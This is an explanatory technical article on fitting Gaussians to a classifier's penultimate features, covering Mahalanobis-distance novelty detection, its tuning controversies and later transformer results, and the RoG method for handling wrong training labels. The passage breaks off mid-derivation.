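# Fitting Gaussians to a classifier's internal features to detect novel inputs and resist wrong training labels

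## What it means to fit Gaussians to a classifier's features

Fitting Gaussians to a classifier's features is a machine learning technique that adds a simple statistical model to a trained neural network. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. In a neural network, successive layers of arithmetic turn the photograph into a much shorter list of numbers, called features, and a last layer uses them to choose a class. The technique leaves the network unchanged and models the features. For each class, such as cats, it computes the average and spread of the features from that class's training photographs. It then uses these to describe the class by a Gaussian, which is the bell curve extended to many dimensions.

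An input whose features lie far from every class is probably unlike anything in the training data. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used this idea to detect such inputs. The Gaussians also form a second classifier, which picks the class whose Gaussian best fits the input. In *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019) used this classifier to limit the damage from wrong training labels.

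### Features and the softmax

The numbers that the network computes just before its final layer are the input's features, and the layer that produces them is the penultimate layer. Write $f(x)$ for the features of an input $x$ and $d$ for how many numbers they comprise. In SwinV2-B, one of the image networks that Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined, $d$ is 1,024. The final layer computes one score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

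$$P(y=c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top f(x) + b_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'}^\top f(x) + b_{c'})}$$

Here $w_c$ and $b_c$ are the weights and the constant for class $c$. Training adjusts every weight in the network so that the output for the correct class is close to 1 on the training examples. People read the outputs as probabilities and the largest as the network's confidence.

Softmax outputs are an unreliable measure of confidence for inputs far from the training data. They must sum to one over the listed classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these". They also depend only on differences between logits. If a single pattern in the features separates cats from dogs, a photograph of a lorry that happens to produce that pattern strongly will be classified as a cat with high confidence. Lee and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a softmax can be confident about any input far from the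 decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie, even if the input is abnormal.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a version of this. A ReLU network, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays inside one region. Its logits then grow in proportion to the multiplier, at a different rate for each class, so the gap between the largest logit and the others widens without limit and the confidence tends to 100%. The proof covers almost every starting input and requires only that no two classes have the same linear part in a region. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common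 fix for overconfidence, does not help, because the gap outgrows any constant.

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and nobody can scale a photograph up forever. They also proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training examples, avoid the problem by giving nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class to the softmax also rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Both remedies change how the network is built or trained. The Gaussian fit is attractive partly because it can be applied to a network that somebody else has already trained.

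### Two tasks and their measures

Novelty detection means flagging inputs that belong to none of the training classes or come from another source. Most papers call it out-of-distribution detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reserves "novelty detection" for the case of a single familiar class, but notes that researchers use the terms interchangeably. The broader sense suits a classifier with many classes. The difficulty of the task depends on how far the novel inputs are from the training classes. For a network that has learned dog breeds, a wolf is near novelty and a page of print is far novelty.

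A detector gives each input a novelty score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers mostly judge detectors by two numbers. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random novel input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of novel inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. "Positive" here means familiar, which can confuse readers used to medical tests. Some papers report the complement, the share of novel inputs caught, as the true negative rate.

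The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. Lee and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as birds, cats and lorries, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. When they used low softmax confidence as the sign of novelty, the AUROC was 89.9%, which seems respectable. But the FPR95 was 67.5%, meaning that a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted about two thirds of the house numbers.

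The second task is learning despite label noise, meaning that some training labels are wrong. Lee and colleagues tested four kinds in 2019. In uniform noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. In flip noise, all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. Semantic noise consists of plausible mistakes. To produce it, they trained a weak classifier on a small part of the data (5% for CIFAR-10) and used it to label the rest, so cats were often labelled as dogs but not as cars. Between 32% and 38% of the resulting labels were wrong. In open-set noise, the mislabelled example belongs to none of the classes, such as a chair or a door labelled "bird". The measure for this task is accuracy on correctly labelled test examples.

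Open-set noise connects the two tasks because each such example is a novel input in the training set. None of the available labels is correct for it, so choosing a different one cannot fix the error.

### The fit and the score

Suppose there are $N$ training examples, $N_c$ of them with label $c$. The fit consists of a share, a mean and a spread:

$$\hat\pi_c = \frac{N_c}{N}, \qquad \hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c)^\top$$

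The class prior $\hat\pi_c$ is the fraction of training examples labeled $c$, and $\hat\mu_c$ is the mean feature vector of those examples. The covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies around the class means and how pairs of features vary together. All classes share this matrix, which many papers call "tied". It is the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size, so the fitted Gaussians have different centers but the same shape. The priors, means and covariance are maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the training features most probable under the model, and computing them takes a single pass over the data.

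The Mahalanobis score of an input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean in units of the fitted covariance:

$$M(x) = \min_c \,(f(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\hat\mu_c)$$

If the features do not vary together, this amounts to dividing each squared difference by that feature's variance and adding up the results. A deviation of a given size therefore counts for more in a feature that hardly varies within a class. A high value means novel. (Many papers put a minus sign in front, so that high values mean familiar.)

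If the Gaussians are exactly right, the squared distance of a familiar input from its own class mean follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and the threshold can be read from a table. Few people rely on this with real networks. They usually set the threshold, as Müller and Hein do, at the value that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which works whatever shape the features' distribution has. With this threshold, a bad fit harms detection by giving novel inputs smaller distances than familiar ones.

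The relative Mahalanobis score is a variant for detecting novel inputs that resemble the training data. It fits a single Gaussian to all classes together, then subtracts from $M(x)$ the squared Mahalanobis distance to that Gaussian's mean, computed with its own covariance.

The fitted model is a Gaussian mixture, with density $\sum_c \hat\pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(f;\hat\mu_c,\hat\Sigma)$ over the features of the whole training set. In the usual mixture problem, it is unknown which component each point came from, so the standard method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating the memberships and re-estimating the components. Here each class is one component and the labels give the memberships, so only the components need to be estimated. However, wrongly labelled examples count as much as correctly labelled ones in the averages used for the fit. One way to reduce their influence is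 to use the minimum covariance determinant estimator, which excludes outliers by computing the mean and covariance of a class from the subset of its points with the smallest covariance determinant, roughly the most compact subset.

A natural extension is to give each class its own covariance, which lets the classes differ in shape and makes the boundaries between them curved. Statisticians call this quadratic discriminant analysis, and they call the version with a shared covariance linear discriminant analysis. According to the tutorial *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (2019), the quadratic version is the best possible classifier if the classes are Gaussian, and the linear version is the best possible if their covariances are also equal. Estimating a separate covariance for each class requires more training data. A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has 524,800 distinct entries,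 and one estimated from only 500 training examples is not invertible, so the score for that class would be undefined without some correction.

The other extension allows several Gaussians per class, for example one for cats seen from the front and one for cats seen from the side. The labels then identify each point's class but not its component, so fitting the model uses expectation-maximisation again.

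### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

The case for expecting Gaussian features at all began with a short piece of algebra. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given the features is proportional to the prior times the Gaussian density. The logarithm of that product, apart from a constant that is the same for all classes, is

$$\log \pi_c - \tfrac12 (f-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu_c) = \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}f - \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c - \tfrac12 f^\top\Sigma^{-1}f$$

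The last term contains no $c$, because the covariance is shared, and it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. What remains is

$$P(y=c\mid f) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top f + b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}^\top f + b_{c'})}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c$$

This is exactly a softmax. With separate covariances the quadratic term would differ between classes and survive.

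The Mahalanobis score retains the cancelled term, which grows as the features move away from the origin in any direction. A softmax and a Gaussian fit can therefore give the same class probabilities but very different measures of how familiar the input is.

### An example in two dimensions

In an example with two features and two classes with equal priors, the class means are $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$. The classes share a diagonal covariance, with variance 1 horizontally and 0.04 vertically, so each class is a wide, flat ellipse. With two features, the 95% chi-squared threshold is 5.99.

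The point $(2,0)$ lies halfway between the classes. Its squared distance to each mean is $2^2/1 = 4$, so its score is 4 and the posterior is 50/50. The score is below the threshold, so the point is classified as familiar even though the posterior favors neither class.

The point $(0,1)$ lies directly above the first mean. Its squared distance is $1^2/0.04 = 25$ to that mean and $16 + 25 = 41$ to the second. The odds in favour of the first class are $e^{(41-25)/2} = e^8$, about 2,981 to 1, so its posterior probability is about 99.97%. The detector still flags the point because its score is 25.

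| Point | Mahalanobis score | Posterior for the first class | Flagged at 5.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | 50% | no |
| (0, 1) | 25 | 99.97% | yes |

Ambiguity and novelty are thus different properties, and a detector based on low confidence would have flagged the wrong point. In this example, the second class's logit minus the first's is $4f_1 - 8$, where $f_1$ is the horizontal coordinate, so the vertical coordinate has no effect on the classifier's answer. The Mahalanobis score, however, is most sensitive to the vertical coordinate, because familiar points hardly vary along it. Confidence also keeps rising to the right of the second class. At $(10,0)$, six standard deviations beyond that class's mean, the softmax is more confident than at the mean.

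It is disputed whether such unused directions help, and the relative score treats them in the opposite way from the plain score. A single Gaussian fitted to both classes has mean $(2,0)$, horizontal variance 5 and vertical variance 0.04. The squared distance of $(0,1)$ from it is $0.8 + 25 = 25.8$, so the relative score is $25 - 25.8 = -0.8$, the same as at the first class mean. The point $(2,0)$ gets a relative score of 4. The subtraction has removed the effect of the vertical direction and reversed the order of the two points. This helps if the vertical coordinate carries only irrelevant variation, but hurts if novel inputs stand out in that coordinate.

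Both scores can use only the information that the network preserves in its features. If the network had discarded the vertical coordinate, the input at $(0,1)$ would have landed on the first class mean, and no Gaussian could have distinguished it from a typical member of that class. Researchers call it feature collapse when a network maps novel inputs to the same region of feature space as familiar ones.

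Wrong labels also distort the fit. Suppose that a fifth of the labels in each class are swapped and, unrealistically, that the features stay where they were. The estimated means move inward to $(0.8,0)$ and $(3.2,0)$, and the horizontal variance rises from 1 to 3.56. The boundary between the classes remains at 2 because the errors are symmetrical, so the Gaussian classifier makes the same decisions as before, but its confidence at $(0,0)$ falls from 99.97% to 79%. The detector is affected more. A novel input at $(7,0)$ scored 9 under the clean fit and was flagged, but now it scores 4.1 and passes. If the errors were mostly in one direction, the boundary would shift too.

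### Why a softmax does not imply Gaussian features

The algebra derives a softmax from Gaussian classes. In 2018 Lee and colleagues tentatively inferred the reverse, that because the two posteriors have the same form, the features of a softmax classifier "might also follow the class-conditional Gaussian distribution". The robust classifier paper repeated this inference a year later, and *CAFA* (2022), a paper on adapting networks to changed data, presents it as theoretical background for assuming Gaussian features.

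The inference is not logically valid, and Rubinstein and Hastie had already explained why in *Discriminative vs Informative Learning* (1997). They showed that a linear discriminant restricts only the ratio between class densities. Multiplying any density, called the "carrier", by a factor $\exp(w_c^\top f)$ for each class and rescaling gives class densities whose posterior is a softmax with linear logits. A Gaussian is one of infinitely many possible carriers. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) makes the same point for two classes, stating that logistic regression, the two-class softmax applied directly to data, fits the linear form without any assumption about the distribution.

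Suppose the horizontal coordinates in the example stay the same, but the vertical coordinates in both classes now lie in two narrow bands, at heights 1 and −1. The correct softmax is exactly the same as before, so inspecting its weights can't reveal the change. But $(0,1)$ is now as typical as any point in the first class, while $(0,0)$, where the fitted Gaussian has its peak and the score is zero, lies in the empty gap between the bands.

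The Gaussian shape is a hypothesis about the features that training produces, and only measurement can support it. Müller and Hein split it into two assumptions, that the features of each class are normally distributed and that all classes have the same covariance, and found both badly violated in some networks. In those networks, the length of the feature vector (the feature norm) varied far more than it would under the fitted Gaussians.

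### Roots in statistics and speech recognition

Ronald Fisher published his discriminant analysis in 1936 as a way to classify specimens from several measurements. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis proposed the distance named after him in the same year. Later statisticians asked whether it is better to use a generative classifier, which models how the data of each class arise, or a discriminative one, which models only the boundary between classes. Fisher's method is generative when interpreted as fitting a Gaussian to each class, and a softmax network is discriminative.

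Efron (1975) calculated that when the classes really are Gaussian, logistic regression, a discriminative method, is typically between one half and two thirds as effective as the Gaussian method, so it needs correspondingly more data to do as well. When the classes are not Gaussian, the Gaussian method can do worse by a much larger margin. Rubinstein and Hastie trained both methods on simulated sets of five examples per class. With Gaussian classes, the average error was 7.6% for the Gaussian method and 8.1% for logistic regression; in one of their non-Gaussian cases, it was 9.6% and 4.1%. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) showed that which method is better can also depend on the amount of data. It compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative method that treats the features as independent within each class. Naive Bayes may approach its final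 error with much less data, though that error is higher than logistic regression's.

By the time of deep networks, most people had settled on discriminative methods. Ng and Jordan quote learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik's advice to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". That advice is sound for choosing among known classes, but novelty detection is the more general problem. Whether an input resembles the training data depends on how the inputs themselves are distributed, and discriminative training throws that information away, as Rubinstein and Hastie observed.

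Speech engineers had meanwhile tried using both kinds of model in series. Ellis, Hermansky and Sharma (2000), in *Tandem connectionist feature extraction for conventional HMM systems*, trained a network to recognise 24 speech sounds, then used expectation-maximisation to fit Gaussian mixtures to its outputs, with several components for each part of a word. They used the outputs before the softmax because these were closer to Gaussian than the very skewed probabilities after it. On spoken digits with background noise, the combination made on average 64.5% as many word errors as a recogniser with Gaussian mixtures alone, while a system that used the network's probabilities directly made 84.6% as many. They aimed to recognise familiar words better, and they fitted the Gaussians to the final outputs, one step after the penultimate features that most detectors now use.

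## The case for the fit as a detector of novel inputs

The main argument for the Gaussian fit is that a network's features contain information about novelty that its output lacks. Training teaches a classifier only to separate the listed classes, and in 2018 Lee and colleagues called the resulting softmax output "label-overfitted". The 34-layer ResNet in most of their experiments, an image network, computes 512 features. With ten classes, its softmax depends on only nine differences between logits, so at least 503 independent directions in feature space don't affect the output. A novel input that differs from the training data only along these directions has unusual features but gets an ordinary softmax output, as the point $(0,1)$ did in the two-dimensional example.

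Measuring how unusual the features are also takes little computation, because the fit doesn't require retraining the classifier. Apart from a constant and a factor of two, the Mahalanobis score is the negative log density under the nearest Gaussian. This relationship doesn't guarantee that the density is accurate, so the case for the fit depends on experiments.

### Classifying with the Gaussians

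Lee and colleagues first checked whether the Gaussians describe the classes well enough to classify images. They assigned each test image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance and compared the accuracy with that of the softmax. They tested the ResNet and a DenseNet, another common design, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (the pictures of house numbers). For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they used two ready-made ResNets and also took the class priors into account.

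| Network | Data | Softmax accuracy | Gaussian accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 93.61% | 94.13% |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 78.08% | 77.86% |
| ResNet, 34 layers | SVHN | 96.62% | 96.58% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.16% | 94.76% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.64% | 74.01% |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 96.42% | 96.32% |
| ResNet, 101 layers | ImageNet | 75.66% | 73.49% |
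| ResNet, 18 layers | ImageNet | 68.69% | 63.32% |

On the small images, the Gaussian and softmax classifiers are nearly equal in accuracy, except with the DenseNet on CIFAR-100. This surprised Lee and colleagues, because generative classifiers trained from scratch usually do much worse than a softmax. Here, softmax training had already separated the classes before the Gaussians were fitted. The Gaussian classifier loses more accuracy on ImageNet, but less with the network that had learned its training data better. Averaging the two classifiers' logits with a suitable weight recovered the DenseNet's lost accuracy on CIFAR-100, bringing it to 77.71%.

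Equal accuracy means that the fit puts the boundaries between classes in about the right places. It is weak evidence about density, because classes that lie in two narrow bands with a gap at the mean could pass the same check. A comparison on TinyImageNet, a set of everyday photographs in 200 classes, is more relevant. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis score separated these photographs from familiar ones better than softmax confidence or Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean did. So the covariance adds information beyond the class means.

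The Gaussian classifier can also take on new classes without retraining the network, a task known as class-incremental learning. Given labelled examples of a new class, Lee and colleagues computed its mean and its covariance $\hat\Sigma_{C+1}$, then replaced the shared covariance with $\frac{C}{C+1}\hat\Sigma + \frac{1}{C+1}\hat\Sigma_{C+1}$, where $C$ is the number of existing classes. In one test they trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and added the other half one at a time. They scored each method by the area under the curve of accuracy on old classes against accuracy on new ones. The Gaussian classifier reached 40.0%, a softmax classifier whose last layer they kept retraining with a few stored examples of the old classes reached 32.7%, and a classifier based on Euclidean distance reached 32.9%. When they started from all of CIFAR-100 and added 100 ImageNet classes, the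 figures were 22.1%, 15.6% and 17.1% respectively. The method needs labelled examples of each new class, so someone still has to recognise that the inputs flagged as novel form a class and name it.

### The full detector

Lee and colleagues' detector computes the Mahalanobis score of the penultimate features, but it also adds a small change to the input and combines scores from many layers.

The first step is to fit Gaussians at the end of every block of layers. The features at layer $\ell$ form a grid of values for each channel, and averaging over each grid gives a vector $f_\ell(x)$ with one number per channel. Each layer has its own class means $\hat\mu_{\ell,c}$ and a covariance $\hat\Sigma_\ell$ shared across classes.

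For a new input, the algorithm finds the nearest class $\hat c$ at a given layer and then alters the input slightly:

$$\hat x = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\,(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,\hat c})^\top\hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1}(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,\hat c})\right)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel would increase the distance. The algorithm changes every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the opposite direction, which makes the image a little more typical of its nearest class, and then computes the layer's score $M_\ell$ from the altered image. This helps if familiar images move toward their class by more than novel ones do, because the gap between them then widens. Lee and colleagues observed a wider gap but did not explain it.

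The last step combines the layers' scores into a single number, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$. A logistic regression learns the weights $\alpha_\ell$ from images already marked as familiar or novel, and it should give a layer that is useless for the task a weight near zero. The method uses several layers because early ones retain details of the image that later ones drop. In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, scores from earlier layers often detected images from TinyImageNet and LSUN, which contains photographs of scenes, better than scores from the final features did.

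The detector takes much more computation than the plain score, because the input change requires a backward pass through the network for each layer. Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, timed it on a DenseNet. A batch of 128 images took 0.67 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for their own method, which needs one forward pass.

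### What each part contributes

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of each addition on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers as the novel inputs. They compared the results with softmax confidence and with ODIN, a detector by Liang, Li and Srikant. ODIN divides the logits by a constant, changes the input slightly to raise the largest softmax probability, and uses the resulting probability as its measure of familiarity. The table gives the share of house numbers detected when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images.

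| Detector | House numbers caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.47% | 89.88% |
| ODIN | 86.55% | 96.65% |
| Plain Mahalanobis score | 54.51% | 93.92% |
| with the input change | 92.26% | 98.30% |
| with all layers combined | 91.45% | 98.37% |
| with both | 96.42% | 99.14% |

The plain score is 22 percentage points higher than softmax confidence but 32 points lower than ODIN. Either addition alone raises it by about 37 points, which is more than the gain from replacing softmax confidence with Gaussians. The argument that features hold more information than the output therefore explains only part of the final result, and one of the additions, the input change, is similar to one ODIN already used.

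The comparison with ODIN is somewhat unfair to the plain score, however, because Lee and colleagues used house numbers to choose ODIN's settings, while the plain score has no settings to adjust. When they chose the settings without house numbers, ODIN caught only 40.3%, fewer than the plain score did.

The full detector beat ODIN in all 18 combinations of network, training set and novel set. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it detected 91.4% of LSUN scenes, compared with 41.2% for ODIN. It also still performed well with few training images and, in a separate test, with random training labels. Lee and colleagues had also trained a network, together with an image generator, to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. The detector typically did better on an ordinary network than ODIN did on this one, which supports the claim that retraining is unnecessary, at least on these datasets.

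### Tuning on the novelty under test

The main objection to these results is that Lee and colleagues tuned $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights on the same kind of novel images they tested on. For each pair of familiar and novel datasets, they used 1,000 images from the pair for tuning and other images from the pair for testing. A detector tuned to tell CIFAR-10 from house numbers is partly a house-number classifier, and in real use nobody knows beforehand what the novel inputs will look like.

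Lee and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiments with adversarial images in place of novel ones. Adversarial images are familiar images with small pixel changes calculated to make the classifier err. For the ResNet, the shares of novel images caught were as follows.

| Training set | Novel set | Tuned on the novel set | Tuned on adversarial images | ODIN, tuned on the novel set |
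|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4% | 75.8% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.1% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9% | 98.1% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 90.9% | 70.3% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9% | 56.6% | 45.6% |

With CIFAR-10, the drop in detection is small except on house numbers. It is severe with CIFAR-100, where the detector goes from missing one house number in twelve to missing more than half. The drop also depends on the network, since a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 caught 91.4% of the LSUN scenes under either kind of tuning. Detection probably drops because adversarial images still look like familiar photographs, so the layers that expose them may not be the ones that expose house numbers.

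When both methods were tuned on adversarial images, the detector still caught more novel inputs than ODIN in every case. Lee and colleagues also wrote that the detector tuned this way outperforms ODIN tuned on the novel images. That is true of 15 of their 18 combinations. The three exceptions all involve house numbers, and two of them are in the table above. The third is the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, where the detector caught 62.2% and ODIN caught 70.6%.

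NeurIPS 2018 published three reviews of the paper by Lee and colleagues. One reviewer found its claims well supported, but the other two had doubts about the experiments. The first of these wrote that if you know what the novel data look like, detection is a "typical toy problem of two class classification", and wanted the paper to give more prominence to the experiments with adversarial tuning, which the reviewer found interesting. The same reviewer complained that nobody had analysed why all classes should share a covariance or whether the features are Gaussian, which seemed doubtful for layers far from the output. The second called the results surprisingly good and asked whether they came from the Mahalanobis distance, the use of features, the combination of layers or the logistic regression. The component table partly separates these contributions, but it has no row that applies the same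 two additions to Euclidean distance.

A fairer test is to tune on one kind of novelty and measure on another. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed such a test, using three datasets, because the outliers available for tuning may differ from those encountered in use. Techapanurak and colleagues applied this scheme to the 2018 detector, using the detector's published code and a larger collection of novel datasets. The average AUROC varied widely with the choice of tuning set. For example, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, tuning on scenes or random noise worked best for detecting TinyImageNet, while tuning on handwritten digits or printed letters worked best for detecting pictures of clothes.

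Techapanurak and colleagues were promoting a rival method without such settings, which replaces the network's last layer and retrains it. Some of their results count against the 2018 detector even under the generous rules. When they tuned it on photographs of food and tested it on others, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 67.1%, compared with 84.4% for softmax confidence. They also found that the images in a widely shared cropped test set had a black frame two pixels wide. Familiar images have no such frame, so it should make novel ones easier to detect, and it did for softmax confidence. But on cropped LSUN scenes, with another ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the frame lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 91.1% to 80.5%. Lee and colleagues had used resized images, so the frames did not affect their figures.

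### Doing without novel data

Later researchers dropped whatever depended on novel examples. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) considers only the results with adversarial tuning, which it treats as more realistic. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the weighted combination of layers because learning the weights requires explicit novel data. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) sets $\varepsilon$ to zero when no novel examples are available because there is no principled way to choose it. Without the layer weighting and with $\varepsilon$ at zero, only the plain score remains, which had caught 54.51% of the house numbers and performed worse than ODIN.

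For detectors that have settings, the problem is still open. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several recent detectors on different novel sets from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, and found that the choice of tuning set could change which detector performed best. Their solution is to leave a few classes out of the training data, train a network on the rest, and tune the detector to flag the missing classes. They repeat this with different classes left out. The method needs no outside data, but it requires training a series of extra networks, the kind of extra training that the Gaussian fit was meant to avoid.

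### Pretrained transformers and the return of the plain score

The plain score looked especially weak when novel inputs resembled familiar ones. A common test of this takes CIFAR-100 as familiar and CIFAR-10 as novel. The two sets share no classes, but CIFAR-10's cars and lorries resemble CIFAR-100's buses and pickup trucks. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet trained from scratch reached an AUROC of 74.9% with the plain score and 80.1% with softmax confidence.

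Better networks changed this. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on CIFAR-100. They then computed the plain Mahalanobis score from the penultimate features alone, without the input change. A Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached an AUROC of 96% on the test when combined with some ResNet layers, up from a previous best of about 85%.

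| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis score | AUROC, softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (BiT), smaller | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| ResNet (BiT), larger | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| Vision Transformer | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| Vision Transformer with ResNet layers | 91.71% | 96.23% | 92.08% |

Most of the improvement over 85% came from the network, since softmax confidence alone reached 92% on the best one. The Gaussian fit added another four points. A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the fit works on it. The larger ResNet classified slightly better than the plain Vision Transformer but was clearly worse at detecting novel inputs. Pretraining with labels also helped, raising a Vision Transformer's score from 88.8% to 93.1%, even when Fort and colleagues stopped its fine-tuning early to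 lower its accuracy to that of the one pretrained without labels.

Pretraining alone was not enough. Ren and colleagues found that a pretrained Vision Transformer had an AUROC of only 67.2% before fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 and 94.4% afterwards. They suggest that fine-tuning removes features that don't help to separate the classes or detect novel inputs, and that had been obscuring the useful ones. This explanation is in tension with the original argument for the fit, because if they are right, some of the information that features carry beyond the class labels makes detection worse.

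An AUROC of 96% may be near the limit for these images. One of the researchers tried the reverse task by hand, picking out the CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of both sets, and also scored about 96%. Some of the detector's worst errors were errors in the data, such as a fox labelled as a cat. But a threshold that caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would have wrongly flagged 18.7% of the familiar ones. The CIFAR-10 images were also novel only in a limited sense. They matched none of the labels used for fine-tuning, but ImageNet-21k contains plenty of ordinary animals and vehicles, so the network had probably been pretrained on similar images.

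Fort and colleagues also trained BERT, a transformer originally designed for text, to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA, with bacteria discovered later as the novel inputs. The AUROC of the plain score rose from 64.8% with an older network to 77.5%. But this result again relied on knowledge of the novel inputs, because they used a validation set with novel bacteria to choose which stage of training to take the network from. Ren and colleagues reported that the score's AUROC peaks early in training, while the network still classifies rather poorly, and falls to 55.9% by the end, not far above chance.

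Fort and colleagues also used novel examples directly, by training a small classifier on the transformer's features with the CIFAR-10 classes included as extra classes. Training on one image per CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. When people can collect a few examples of the novel inputs they are worried about, training on them this way is a better use of them than tuning $\varepsilon$.

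The success with transformers helped make the plain score popular again. Ren and colleagues called the penultimate layer the most common choice in 2021, and Müller and Hein wrote in 2025 that the field had moved to using these features alone. They count the score among the most effective for networks trained on ImageNet, but found that its performance varied greatly across the 44 they tested. On a set of novel images called NINCO, one Vision Transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%, compared with 58.2% for SwinV2-B, which is more accurate at 87.1%. The score has been less useful for small networks without large-scale pretraining. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), the plain score of an 18-layer ResNet averaged an AUROC of only 68.8% on OpenOOD's tests of near novelty.

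## The case for the fit as a remedy for wrong training labels

With correct training labels, the Gaussian classifier offers little gain in accuracy over the softmax. In the 2018 comparison, it classified small photographs about as well, and often slightly worse. The gain is larger when some labels are wrong. A photograph of a lorry labelled "cat" produces a large training loss for as long as the network classifies it as a lorry, so training keeps adjusting the softmax weights to fit the wrong label. A Gaussian fit only takes averages, so if 5,000 examples carry the label "cat", that photograph shifts the class mean by about one five-thousandth of the distance between them.

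Lee and colleagues proposed the Robust Generative classifier (RoG) in 2019. It builds on the observation that, even in a network trained with wrong labels, the features of correctly labelled examples form a cluster for each class, with the mislabelled examples lying around the clusters like outliers. A lorry mislabelled as a cat, for example, still has features unlike those of most cats. RoG therefore fits the class Gaussians with a method that tries to exclude the outliers, and classifies with these Gaussians instead of the softmax. It can work only if the classes are still reasonably separate in the features after training.

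### How wrong labels distort an ordinary fit

Suppose that a share $\delta$ of the examples labelled $c$ are wrong. The correct ones have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the wrong ones have mean $\mu_{out}$ and covariance $\Sigma_{out}$. With plenty of data, the ordinary estimates approach

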